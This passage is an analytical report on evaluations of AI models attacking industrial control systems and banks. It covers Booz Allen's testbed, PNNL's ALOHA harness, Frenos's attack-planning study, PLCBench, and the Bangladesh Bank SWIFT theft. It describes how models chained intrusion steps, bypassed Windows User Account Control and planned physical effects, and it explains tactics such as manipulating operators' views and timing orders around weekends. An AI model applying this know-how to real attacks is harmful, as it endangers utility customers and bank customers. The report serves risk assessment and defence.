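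Help Net Security concludes that a 16-minute attack leaves human defenders almost no time to step in. That seems right for a plant whose staff would respond to a slower attack within hours. The AI defender that shut out an attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* took 32 minutes just to notice it. But few small plants have anyone who could respond within hours, and an attacker gains little from speed if the victim would not notice for a week. It is also unclear whether the 16 minutes include time spent waiting for approval.

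In attacks on such victims, saving expertise matters more than saving time. Help Net Security says a single run combined work that used to require several specialists and take days. That is plausible, but it does not come from a comparison on this testbed. A human-uplift study could measure the saving by giving the same eight objectives to industrial engineers and to ordinary hackers, with and without a model.

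Meeting eight objectives out of eight also means only that a model met each objective at least once. It does not show how often a model would succeed on repeated attempts. That rate would matter a great deal to an attacker whose first failure alerts the plant, though it may not matter to one who can retry freely.

Eurasia Review adds that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and that nobody has repeated the work independently. The company's commercial interest applies here too, since Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises managed security monitoring alongside the Chantilly laboratory. Booz Allen accepts that the consequences at a real site would depend on the site's layout, equipment and engineered safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

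Without the models' names, a plant owner cannot tell whether the models are publicly available or whether their makers had switched off safeguards for the test.

### Replaying a known attack on a water plant

A year earlier, in summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used a much weaker AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant. The purpose was defensive. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that defenders imitate a particular attacker or attack to find out where their monitoring fails, then repeat the test after making changes.

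The plant is one of several platforms that PNNL runs for CISA and that defenders train on. They are scale models built by researchers, and the others include a wastewater plant, a freight rail yard and a hydroelectric dam, according to PNNL (2024).

PNNL also built the harness, which it calls ALOHA. A user describes an attack in plain language, and ALOHA turns the description into a chain of actions, partly with tools the researchers wrote beforehand. PNNL (2026) says ALOHA automates almost the entire process with guidance from a person and generates its own fixes for errors it meets.

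The headline result is that work on an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours instead of weeks, but accounts differ on what that work was. Anthropic describes it as reconstructing the attack, while PNNL describes it as defending against the attack. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, writes that ALOHA completed the attack sequence in that time. These may all be parts of one exercise, but they are different tasks, and an attacker would benefit mainly from reconstructing or completing the attack.

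PNNL estimated the figure of several weeks and did not time experts on the same job. AFCEA gives a second comparison of the same kind, based on a leaked handbook of 30 to 40 pages from the ransomware group Conti. A few years ago, a person took 20 to 30 days to turn the handbook into working attack steps, and ALOHA takes about an hour. Even if both estimates overstate the saving several times over, ALOHA still saves a lot of time. But it saves that time on rebuilding an attack that someone else had already worked out, which is easier than devising one for an unfamiliar plant.

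Sonnet 4 probably could not have carried out the water-plant attack alone. AISI found that even Sonnet 4's successor, Sonnet 4.5, could reliably complete only tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. Most of the skill needed for the 100-step attack probably came from the description of the attack, the researchers' tools and the person guiding the process.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the model knew of water plants. It is better evidence of how much a good harness can help a mediocre model. That raises a different worry, because once an expert has built such a harness, people with much less expertise could use it.

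Anthropic gives one example of Claude adapting. The researchers had supplied a tool to bypass User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program makes important changes. When the tool failed, Claude switched to a different known technique. This was resourceful, but it is a skill for ordinary Windows computers. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the water in the model plant, or whether the attack changed the process at all.

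### Planning without acting

Frenos tested only planning, without a network or equipment. In October 2026 it published results for ten models: six leading commercial models, two American open-weight ones and two foreign ones. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions it could take and the objective. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and Frenos used a simulator to check whether the plan would have achieved the objective.

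Most of the 16,980 tests that Frenos counts covered much less than a complete plan. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the total down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The widely quoted success rates are for the attempts at a complete plan.

| Models | Share of complete plans that worked |
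|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Some press reports have confused the first two rows. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ gives 17.9 to 31.9 per cent as the "complete success" rates of the three most advanced models. A reader could conclude that the best models produced a plausible plan nine times out of ten but a fully working one only two or three times. According to Key4biz, the two sets of figures belong to different models. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) also attributes them to different models, though it describes only the three that did worse as the most advanced.

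Frenos uses two different measures, coverage and consistency. Coverage is the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, and consistency is the share of its attempts that succeeded. A model that tries ten paths ten times each and solves each path exactly once has 100 per cent coverage and 10 per cent consistency. The published rates are shares of attempts, so they correspond to consistency. Booz Allen's result of eight out of eight is closer to coverage.

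Coverage is enough for an attacker who can test plans on a good simulator of the target or on similar equipment, because they can generate many plans and keep the one that works. An attacker who has to try plans on the live plant needs consistency. Assante and Lee write that attackers who want a designed effect usually have to test on similar equipment anyway.

The large gap between the two groups of commercial models may come from a fairly small difference in skill. On a ten-step plan, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed about 90 per cent of the time, compared with only about 18 per cent for a model that gets each step right 84 per cent of the time. A modest improvement could therefore move a model from the lower group to the upper one. Refusals might also explain some of the low scores. Frenos has not named the models, so other researchers cannot check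 either explanation.

Infobae reports the view that freely available models will make such attacks easier sooner or later. Key4biz objects that the study does not establish when open-weight models will match the best commercial ones, or that they inevitably will. One open-weight model scored slightly higher than three of the commercial models, though with about 250 plans per model on average, its lead over the best of those three could be chance. It was far behind the top group. The study tested each model at one point in time, so it cannot show how fast that gap is closing.

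Even with a 90 per cent success rate at planning, far fewer attacks would succeed, because Frenos supplied the information that a real intruder spends most of the time finding. In RangeBench, success rates fell by about three-quarters when the models had only an address and an objective, which gives a rough idea of how much this information matters. The drop may be larger at a plant, where the missing information includes how the process behaves as well as which software is installed.

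The models sometimes left out a necessary step or assumed they had access rights that they did not have. A competent person reviewing the plan could catch such errors, so the people who would gain most from Frenos's best models are those who already know enough to correct them. Frenos describes its configuration as relatively simple. Better tools that give the model context and feedback might remove some of these errors, but Frenos did not test this.

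Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject of its study. In an announcement carried by CIO Influence, the company calls its product an "AI-native Simulated OT Penetration Testing Platform". The product works out attack paths through industrial networks, which is roughly what Frenos asked the models to do. The company therefore knows how to build such a test, but it also benefits if customers believe that AI can plan attacks well.

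### Which links each test covered

In the table, "supplied" means the testers gave the model the result of that step or the means to carry it out. "Not reported" means the published accounts describe no result for the step.

| Link | Cooling Tower | Booz Allen testbed | PNNL water plant | Frenos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a vulnerability | Initial access supplied | Tested, mostly with known weaknesses | Supplied by the known attack | Supplied |
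| 2. Exploit it | Initial access supplied | Tested, with human approval | Tools partly supplied | Supplied as a list of possible actions |
| 3. Move and persist | Movement tested, persistence not reported | Movement tested, persistence not reported | Replayed with supplied tools, persistence not reported | Planned only |
| 4. Reach the control system | Tested in simulation | Tested on real equipment | Replayed from a known attack | Planned only |
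| 5. Produce a physical effect | Simulated at most | Robotic arm moved, with human approval | Not reported | Planned, then checked in a simulator |
| 6. Make the effect last | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

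## From an accepted command to lasting disruption

A command accepted by a controller changes a number or switches an output. The service fails only if the process then responds as the attacker wants, the plant's protections don't stop it, and staff cannot quickly correct the problem.

Zhou and colleagues measured part of this gap by testing five AI models on PLCBench, their testbed of real controllers running simulated processes. Each run was limited to an hour or 100 actions. In 137 of 240 runs, the model changed a value that the process used. In 115, a warning condition lasted at least five seconds, and in 75 the model achieved the full harmful objective and held it for 30 seconds. So 45 per cent of the runs in which the model changed a process value did not achieve the full objective.

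The gap was much smaller for the best model, GPT-5.5, which achieved the objective in 38 of the 40 runs in which it could influence the process. The other four models together did so in 37 of 97 such runs. GPT-5.5 was less reliable overall because it could not always influence the process. It succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations of controller and process, but succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of them.

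### Knowing the process

Specialists use the term process comprehension for knowing what a plant does, how it is built and controlled, and what limits it must stay within. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual sources of this knowledge, which include controller settings, operator-screen settings, records of past readings, network traffic and piping diagrams. An attacker may need several of these, because a piping diagram shows which pump fills which tank but not how quickly.

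PLCBench shows how much success depends on the physical process. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one tank above 85 per cent full, and it succeeded in 25 of the 34 runs in which it could influence the process. In a harder task with four connected tanks, it had to keep one nearly full and another about half full, and it succeeded in only 11 of 33 such runs. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models more data about what was happening inside the three harder processes, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44 to 64 per cent. Detailed monitoring data can therefore help an attacker who can also send commands.

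The idea that AI might supply process comprehension is older than today's language models. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model of a laboratory water-treatment plant using only data from its historian, the database that stores past readings and commands. A second program searched the model for settings that would overflow a tank and found 27 attacks. Such attacks also worked in further tests on the plant itself, which lacked the offline mechanical protections that might have prevented the damage.

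In another experiment, a machine-learning system produced false sensor readings that caused a laboratory plant to harm its own process without triggering its intrusion detection. Cary and Cebul concluded that machine learning would "make the good attackers better" but not help less sophisticated ones. Attackers would still have to steal the data, write code for industrial protocols and place it in the right part of the network.

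General-purpose language models weaken that conclusion because they already have a good deal of engineering knowledge and can write the code. The models in PLCBench were told what the process was, but not which protocol the controller used or which values mattered. In the successful runs, they worked these out by trial and error, which would be riskier at a staffed plant.

Some of the best evidence on how well models reason about physical processes comes from research on running plants safely. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let AI models supervise a simulated chemical plant when something went wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs, while the basic automatic controls failed in 15. In each of those 15 situations, the model also named the correct cause at least once. A fixed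 table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as well but identified the cause in only two of the 15. The model's diagnoses are therefore better evidence of reasoning than its success in keeping the plant within limits.

Alhazmi's models had a description of the plant, its operating limits and a simulator for testing actions. An intruder would have to steal or build all of these. Keeping a plant stable is also a different task from damaging it, although both require understanding cause and effect.

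Other work gives less reason for confidence in the models. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an AI agent drafted a hazard study for an ammonia plant, with 72 accident scenarios and 59 safeguards. No team of engineers has reviewed the study, so its accuracy is unknown. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) notes that language models can interpret piping drawings in inconsistent or physically impossible ways when their output isn't checked. An intruder who relied on such an interpretation might attack the wrong pump.

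### A tank that takes five hours to overflow

Suppose the invented water utility has a tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 70 per cent full. Pumps bring in 160 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 100, so the tank gains 60. An attacker overrides the controller so that the pumps keep running. The tank has room for another 300 cubic metres, so at that rate it will overflow in five hours.

The table shows what three common safeguards would do if the attack began just after an operator's round, the best moment for the attacker.

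| Safeguard | Time after the attack starts | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 85% | 2 hours 30 minutes | 85% | Staff have 2 hours 30 minutes to act |
| Operator's round every four hours | 4 hours | 94% | The operator has one hour to act |
| Independent level switch at 95% | 4 hours 10 minutes | 95% | The pumps stop automatically |

The alarm only gives a technician time to reach the pumps and switch them off. If that takes an hour, the tank stops filling at 91 per cent. If the attacker has falsified the level reading, the alarm never sounds, but the level switch still works because it has its own float and cuts the power to the pumps directly, without using the controller or the network.

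Whether the operator's round catches the attack depends partly on luck. An operator who reads the tank gauge in the first hour sees at most 76 per cent, which may look normal. If only a level above 85 per cent would raise suspicion, the operator has to arrive during the last two and a half hours. For an attack that starts at a random time, a round every four hours has about a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and one every eight hours has about a 31 per cent chance.

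An overflow would flood the ground around the tank, but customers would still have water. To cut them off, the attacker would have to stop the pumps and keep them off for the seven hours it would take the tank to empty. The level switch would not prevent this. Even after the switch has prevented an overflow, the tank holds only nine and a half hours' supply, so staff have to restart the pumps within that time.

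A faster AI cannot make a tank fill sooner. In the *Finals Briefing* (2025) for a hacking competition at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), the industrial security specialist Marina Krotofil explains two delays an attacker faces. Dead time is how long it takes before a command has any visible effect. The time constant is how long the process then takes to complete about 63 per cent of the change. If a process has a time constant of an hour, only about 8 per cent of the change has happened five minutes after it starts to respond. An agent that checks too early could easily conclude that the command had failed and send a different one.

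Defenders have much less time to act with electricity. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and customers lose power before anyone can intervene. Operators can then only limit how long the outage lasts. PLCBench tests processes that respond within its one-hour runs, so it provides little evidence about slow ones like the tank in this example, which could not have overflowed during a run.

### Safety systems and operators

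Safety systems usually work by stopping the process, which halts production. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 22 alarms, standby pumps and 11 independent safety functions, and tested it in 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults. With nobody intervening, 18 ended with the plant stopped, at an estimated total cost of $399,000. When AI agents with a check on their actions took the operator's role, the three better-performing models reduced the number of stops to between five and eight. But these were ordinary faults. An attacker who falsified the sensor readings could mislead an AI or a human operator.

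To damage equipment, an attacker has to get past the safety system, and the attackers behind Triton and the 2016 Kyiv outage both failed to do this. Some protections can't be disabled over a network because they aren't connected to one. Cary and Cebul give the example of a mechanical pressure-release valve on a pipeline.

But a safety limit protects only against conditions its designers considered dangerous. In one PLCBench process, the harmful objective was to keep the temperature above 130°C, but the protective logic did not act until 135°C. Models succeeded in 20 of the 36 runs in which they could influence this process, which shows that a model may not need to defeat a safety system if the harm begins below its limit. Zhou and colleagues put the protective logic in the benchmark's own control programs, so the results do not show whether a model could defeat a separate safety system.

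Operators are harder to predict than a level switch. According to Cary and Cebul, an attacker who blanks the operators' screens has to cause damage quickly, and one who falsifies the readings has to make the screens respond convincingly when an operator issues a command. Even then, an operator may call someone at the site or go and look.

Manual control helps only if the plant has people who know how to use it and equipment that still allows it. A pump with a hand switch is easy to restart, but a process with dozens of linked control loops may be impossible to run by hand for long. PLCBench had no operators, and Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's tests, people approved the models' physical actions instead of trying to stop them.

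### Spare capacity and repair

Even a successful attack on equipment may have no effect on customers. Grid operators generally plan so that the network can lose any one large component without overloading the rest. An attacker who wants a wide blackout therefore has to disable several components, and the right combination depends on demand and on what is already out for maintenance. Water networks can draw on tanks and often on connections to neighbouring areas, but a village with one well and one pump has little backup.

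*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests AI agents on a related planning problem. The agents look for pairs of outages that would overload a small standard test grid. They can also propose remedies. A hidden program recalculates the physics, so an agent cannot score well just by writing a plausible report. The benchmark covers only the state of the grid after power flows have settled. A real blackout may spread through a series of failures before the flows settle.

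*PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models did reasonably well on tasks about a single power device but struggled when they had to analyse several together. Many failures came after the model had found the evidence it needed. Neither benchmark involves an attack, but planning a wide blackout would require this kind of reasoning across many devices, while stopping one small generator would not.

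How long an effect lasts depends on repair. Staff can often reset a locked controller and reload its program within hours if they have a good backup, as they did at the smaller Polish heating plant. A large transformer can take a year or more to replace. An attacker who only stops equipment has to keep staff from restarting it, but one who breaks something hard to replace can lose all access and still leave the service down. PLCBench requires a model to hold its objective for 30 seconds, so success on it is very little evidence of how long a service would be out.

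### A shutdown needs less understanding

Many of these obstacles apply mainly to controlled damage. An attacker who only wants a plant to stop can rely on its safety system to shut it down.

Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues tested how little an attacker needs to know, using the same simulated chemical plant as Alhazmi. Their attacker had only an abstract diagram of how information flowed through the controls, had no simulator to practise on, and could falsify one sensor once. In 748 simulations, the sensors their method picked tended to be ones that could shut the plant down. They report results comparable to those of earlier attacks that relied on detailed knowledge. An attacker could therefore stop this simulated plant with little knowledge of how it worked.

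*ICS-Sniper* (2023) reports a similar result for encrypted traffic between a plant and its control room. The attacker interrupted messages without knowing what they would have done to the process. Every attack reduced plant output on the laboratory testbeds, in some cases after an interruption of about a minute. Neither study shows that an attacker could choose the exact effect or make it last.

A shutdown can also be accidental. Cary and Cebul mention a version of the Havex malware that reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown in 2014 while only collecting information. In Alhazmi's study, the model GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and its corrections drained a vessel and shut down the plant. Across all the models tested, this was the only shutdown in 42 runs with unnecessary interventions. But those models were trying to be careful and could take only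 a limited set of actions. An intruder's agent might well cause more accidents, especially without a simulator to check its actions first.

A shutdown can itself do harm. Alhazmi notes that accidents in chemical plants are concentrated in start-up and shutdown, so an attacker who wants only to cause a nuisance may still endanger people. The operator also loses production until engineers are satisfied that the plant is safe to restart.

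### Measuring the effect

Four measures together would describe the effect of an attack reasonably well:

- **Customers times hours.** Add up the hours each customer went without the service.
- **Time to restore.** Measure the time from the start of the interruption until normal service returns, and record separately when a temporary service began.
- **Damage to equipment.** Record what broke, what it cost and how long a replacement took.
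- **Harm to people.** Count deaths, injuries and illness, including indirect harm where investigators can establish it.

No single measure of disruption is enough. If each of the 225,000 customers affected in Ukraine in 2015 lost power for three hours, the total was 675,000 customer-hours. The British generator was offline for much longer, four days in 2026, but its loss had a negligible effect on supply. Customer-hours also count an hour without power the same in a hospital as in an empty holiday home, and they leave out a town that has running water but has to boil it.

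None of the AI attack evaluations described so far reports any of these measures. Cooling Tower counts completed steps, Booz Allen counts objectives, and Frenos counts plans that work in its simulator. PLCBench comes closest, because it measures the state of the process as well as the model's actions. Vyas and Mercangöz report plant stops and lost money, which are closer to what an owner cares about, but they tested agents trying to keep the plant running. Their count of stops also includes any runs in which the simulation broke down.

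Evaluators could estimate customer-hours by connecting a testbed to a model of the town it serves. The result would depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly staff respond. Suppose the tank in the example supplies 6,000 customers and an agent stops its pumps. If a technician restarts them after two hours, nobody loses water. If the technician takes ten hours, the tank is empty for the last three, and the total is 18,000 customer-hours without water. The agent has shown the same skill in both cases, so evaluators should publish a range of results for different response times, alongside what the agent did.

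### What a testbed can reproduce

Fidelity is how closely a test matches the features of the real plant that affect the result, so a testbed can have high fidelity for one purpose and low fidelity for another. For example, a real controller connected to a simulated tank is good for testing whether a model can send valid commands, but it cannot show whether a pipe would burst.

In a rare comparison, Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with software controllers that all used one common protocol. The models influenced the process in all 60 runs, compared with 57 per cent of runs on the real controllers. Once they had influenced it, they achieved the objective about equally often, in 50 and 55 per cent of cases. The simpler testbed made influencing the process look much easier but hardly changed how often the models then achieved the objective, probably because the simulated processes were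 the same. Real hardware alone does not explain the difference, since the models could read data from two of the four real controllers in nearly every run. Most of the failures came from the other two, which used different protocols.

| Setting | What is real | What is missing or simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated plants (Alhazmi, Vyas and Mercangöz) | No physical equipment | Wear, breakage, human operators |
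| PLCBench | Controllers and their protocols | Equipment damage, the rest of the plant, human operators |
| SUTD's testbeds | Water and power equipment | Full-size equipment, customers, long repairs |
| Locked Shields 2026 | Industrial devices and human defenders | Customers, controlled repetition |

SUTD's installation has physical testbeds for water treatment, water distribution and electric power. The power testbed also supplies the water testbeds, so the installation can show how a failure in one affects the other. In the 2025 competition, ten human teams each had four hours to attack the testbeds. SUTD had promised them recorded network traffic, historian data and a three-hour remote session to learn the systems. They therefore started with much of the knowledge a real intruder might spend months acquiring. Teams also had to explain each attack to a judge and wait for permission to launch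 it. These rules protect the equipment, but they make the competition a poor test of whether an attacker could surprise the staff.

National exercises come closer to testing the response. In Locked Shields, the annual exercise of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, teams defend systems against live attacks. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes the power system planned for 2026, with nearly 70 physical industrial devices, 100 virtual machines and 16 defending teams. To succeed, teams had to keep generating electricity, keep control of the equipment and find the attackers. These are better objectives than retrieving a hidden string. But people make different decisions each time, so one exercise cannot show how often an attack would succeed. The exercise is also far too short to include repairs such as replacing a damaged turbine.

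None of these tests used a working plant. Testing on one would be risky, because the outcome of a useful test is uncertain and a bad one could injure people or cut off service to a town. It would also be impractical, because evaluators need many attempts to estimate a success rate. Zhou and colleagues restored the controller and the process to the same starting state before every run, which nobody can do with a broken pump or contaminated water. According to Alhazmi, no published study has measured how far results from language models controlling simulated plants of this kind apply to real ones.

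Utilities can still test some of the barriers without letting an AI attack anything. They can check an independent level switch during planned maintenance, practise restoring a controller's backup onto a spare, and time how long staff take to reach a remote pumping station and run it by hand. At the invented utility, the last test would show whether a technician can get there before the tank is empty.

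## Banking: a chain that ends in payments

Disrupting a bank means stopping payments, preventing customers from withdrawing cash, or destroying trust in the records of who owns what, rather than damaging equipment such as pumps or turbines. The first three links are much the same as at a utility, because bank staff also work on an office network with accounts and passwords. The last three differ because the process an attacker wants to disrupt consists of records, and some of the most important safeguards belong to other institutions.

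### How a payment moves, and what can stop it

A bank that wants to pay someone abroad in dollars sends a payment message, often through SWIFT, a network that banks own jointly. SWIFT carries the message but doesn't hold the money, which is usually in the bank's account at a correspondent bank, one that holds accounts for other banks. The correspondent checks that the message came from the sending bank's system, takes the money out of the account and passes it on.

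The payment message corresponds to a command sent to a controller. The correspondent bank can confirm which bank sent the message, but not who wrote it. Settlement, when the balances change and the payment counts as made, corresponds to the physical effect. In most large-payment systems, settlement is final, so the sender can't cancel the payment afterwards.

Bank staff check payments through reconciliation, much as a plant operator checks equipment by reading a gauge. They compare their own record of what they sent with the confirmations and statements that come back. This works only if the two records are independent, because an attacker who can alter both can hide a theft.

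Banking's closest equivalent to a safety system is a set of checks on each payment, such as size limits, approval by a second person, and screening for fraud and sanctions. An intruder in the sending bank can't turn off checks at the correspondent or receiving bank, so those checks resemble the independent level switch on a water tank.

If all of these fail, the bank can ask for a reversal. The receiving bank has to agree or a court has to order it, and the money still has to be there. Recovering cash withdrawn from a branch can take years, if it happens at all, even though correcting the ledger may take only minutes.

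### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The fullest official account of the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank is an FBI affidavit that the US Department of Justice published in 2018. In it, the FBI accuses a North Korean state hacking group of the theft, but no court has tested the allegations. The table combines the affidavit's dates with those in later press and court accounts.

| Date | Event |
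|---|---|
| October 2014 | The group starts researching banks in Bangladesh |
| January–February 2015 | Staff receive fake job applications, and at least three computers try to download the malicious file |
| March 2015 | The group has a backdoor in the bank's network |
| May 2015 | Someone opens accounts in the Philippines under false names |
| 29 January 2016 | The group reaches the bank's SWIFT system |
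| 4 February 2016 | The fraudulent payment orders go out |
| 6 February 2016 | Staff find that the SWIFT terminal isn't working |

The group was therefore inside Bangladesh Bank's network for at least ten months before it touched the payment system, which it used less than a week later. It got in with an email and did not have to break into SWIFT's network. It sent genuine SWIFT messages from the bank's own computers, ordering the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out of Bangladesh Bank's account there.

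The thieves also falsified what staff could see. JD Supra's *$90 Million Cyber Thefts from SWIFT* reports that their malware deleted records of the outgoing orders, intercepted confirmations, and altered account balances and printouts. In MITRE's terms, this was manipulation of view, and it targeted reconciliation. The tampering may have exposed them. Financial Advisor's *Printer Error Triggered Race to Halt $1B Cyber Heist* reports that when staff tried to restart the terminal, it displayed a warning that a file was missing or had changed.

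The thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion, but roughly nine-tenths of it never reached them. About $81 million reached the accounts in the Philippines, and another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it. Press investigations at the time reported that the New York Fed paid five of 35 orders and held the other 30, worth about $850 million, partly because a word in the address of the Manila branch matched a name on a sanctions list.

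If that account is right, the check that saved the most money was meant to enforce sanctions and worked by coincidence. Press reports also said that a misspelled name drew attention to the Sri Lankan payment. A language model would probably have spelled the name correctly, but it could hardly have predicted that a street name would trigger a filter in New York. Most of the checks that failed were inside Bangladesh Bank, where the thieves had control, and those that worked were elsewhere.

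The attempt to reverse the transfers came too late. Bangladesh Bank asked for them to be stopped, but only $68,305 was left when the Philippine bank put the accounts on hold, according to a complaint reported by Insurance Journal (2016). The rest passed through a remittance company and casinos, and most of it was still missing in 2018.

The timing of the orders helped the thieves. Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist* dates them to Thursday, 4 February. Bangladesh's weekend began the next day, New York's began on Saturday, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Knowing when each bank's staff are away is the banking equivalent of knowing how fast a tank drains. According to the affidavit, the group looked up correspondent banks' identification codes and, in one case, a time zone before other attempted thefts.

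The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* says that the group attempted to steal a total of at least $1 billion from several banks between 2015 and 2018. At some other banks, according to the affidavit, staff detected the intrusion before any money left, or the banks eventually reversed the transfers.

### Stealing from a bank and stopping it

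The theft was very large, but it disrupted almost nothing. SWIFT said its core messaging service kept working normally, and payments between other banks carried on. A thief needs the payment system to work, at least until the money is out, and also needs somewhere to send the money and people to collect it. That is why the accounts in the Philippines existed nine months before the orders.

A saboteur could simply wipe the computers that send payments. The length of the outage would then depend on the bank's backups, as it does at a plant, but restoring a bank is harder. When the smaller Polish heating plant reloaded its control programs, the water was still in the pipes and staff could measure it. A bank that reloads last night's ledger is missing every payment made since, and has to reconstruct them from messages and other banks' records. If an intruder has been quietly changing balances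 for weeks, the backups contain the false balances too. Changing balances would require much more knowledge of the bank than wiping its computers, but the disruption could last far longer.

A bank's managers may also stop payments themselves because they can't tell which records are accurate, much as Colonial's managers shut down a pipeline that the attackers had not reached. Other banks may cut off the affected bank for the same reason.

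The harm depends heavily on the time of day. Suppose a bank must send its large payments by 6 p.m. and an attack stops it from sending any for four hours. If the attack begins at 9 a.m., the payments go out late but still that day. If it begins at 4 p.m., any payments not yet sent miss the deadline, and companies waiting for that money may be unable to make their own payments. An evaluation would therefore have to record the value of payments that missed their deadline, the time until all parties agreed on the balances, the number of people who couldn't get cash, and, separately, the amount of money never recovered.

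### One bank or a shared provider

Customers of a bank that is offline can often use another bank's card, but there is seldom a second settlement system to switch to. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that, after the test, the Bank of England warned that firms may not be able to switch providers for large payments between financial institutions, because the services are complex and made to order. The Bank asked firms to explore what they could do if such a service failed, and to consider how their own decisions in an outage might affect everyone else.

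When banks share a supplier, one failure can disrupt them all at once. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage in any week. If the outages are independent, three or more banks will be down in the same week only about once in 170 years. If all ten depend on one supplier with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, they will all go down together about once every two years. Each bank's risk is the same in both cases, but the shared supplier puts the financial system in much more danger.

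The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) argues that the financial system has coped with cyberattacks because they rarely succeed and seldom overlap. The board, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, worries most that cheaper attacks could succeed more often and overlap more. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 as an example of a shared failure, which by some estimates cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. The failure was an accident, so it is evidence of how far a failure can spread but not of how easily an attacker could cause one.

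The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) also treats the wider "blast radius" of a breach as the critical concern for stability. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, points to the long chains of software and suppliers that banks share. These are reasonable arguments based on how the financial system is built. But in each published AI cyber range, an agent attacks one organisation's network, so these tests don't measure how much AI would help someone attack fifty banks at once.

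### Testing banks that are open for business

Finance has one kind of test that power and water mostly lack. In threat-led penetration testing, specialists attack a working institution the way a particular real attacker might. The Bank of England runs Britain's scheme, CBEST, with the other UK financial regulators, and the scheme was in its tenth year when the Bank published its *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). One outside company studies who might attack the institution and how, and another carries out the attack. Only a few people at the institution know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice the attack.

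The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the institutions that authorities select to run such tests, normally at least every three years. The tests must cover live systems that support critical functions. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, which is much longer than any AI range run but far shorter than the ten months at Bangladesh Bank.

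TIBER-EU's rules forbid testers to destroy equipment, make uncontrolled changes to data or endanger critical services. Testers can show that they reached the computer that sends payments, but they don't send a huge fraudulent payment to see whether anyone stops it. These tests are therefore very realistic up to the fourth link but mostly leave out the last two, because testing those could do real damage. Nobody tests on a working water plant for the same reason.

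The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per institution. Testers found ordinary weaknesses, including weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, accounts with more rights than they needed, poorly tuned alarms, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff, or a malicious insider. The institutions had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. That is a different skill from keeping intruders out, but the contrast with the test results is a reason not to rely on self-assessment.

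The figure of 469 is hard to use because the Bank doesn't say how many tactics the testers tried. It also doesn't say how many of the 13 tests reached their objective or how long the defenders took to notice. Regulators have good reason to keep individual results secret, but they could publish aggregate figures without naming anyone. These would give AI evaluators a human baseline they badly need.

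The findings suggest that an AI agent would not need a new vulnerability to get far into a bank's network. Agents already exploit reused passwords and excessive access rights on test ranges that imitate office networks.

### No ledger in the range

No published AI evaluation seems to include a bank's core systems, meaning its ledger, its payment gateway and its links to other institutions. The European Systemic Risk Board uses The Last Ones, AISI's office-network range, as its benchmark. The board writes that the latest models can complete every step, while those released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent on average. However, the latest models completed every step only in their best runs, and the range does not include any payments. The results support the board's concern about intrusions, but they provide no evidence about the steps between an intrusion and a failure of settlement.

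A cyber range for banks should be easier to build than one for water systems. A copy of a ledger behaves much like the original, because both are software, and testers can reset it repeatedly without breaking anything. The hard part would be simulating the people and institutions that use the ledger. The range would need a correspondent bank that screens payment orders and asks questions, staff who reconcile accounts, and a calendar with weekends and deadlines. It still could not show whether frightened customers would withdraw their money. Central banks are well placed to build it, since they run settlement systems and keep test versions of them for their members.

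### What the authorities did after Mythos Preview

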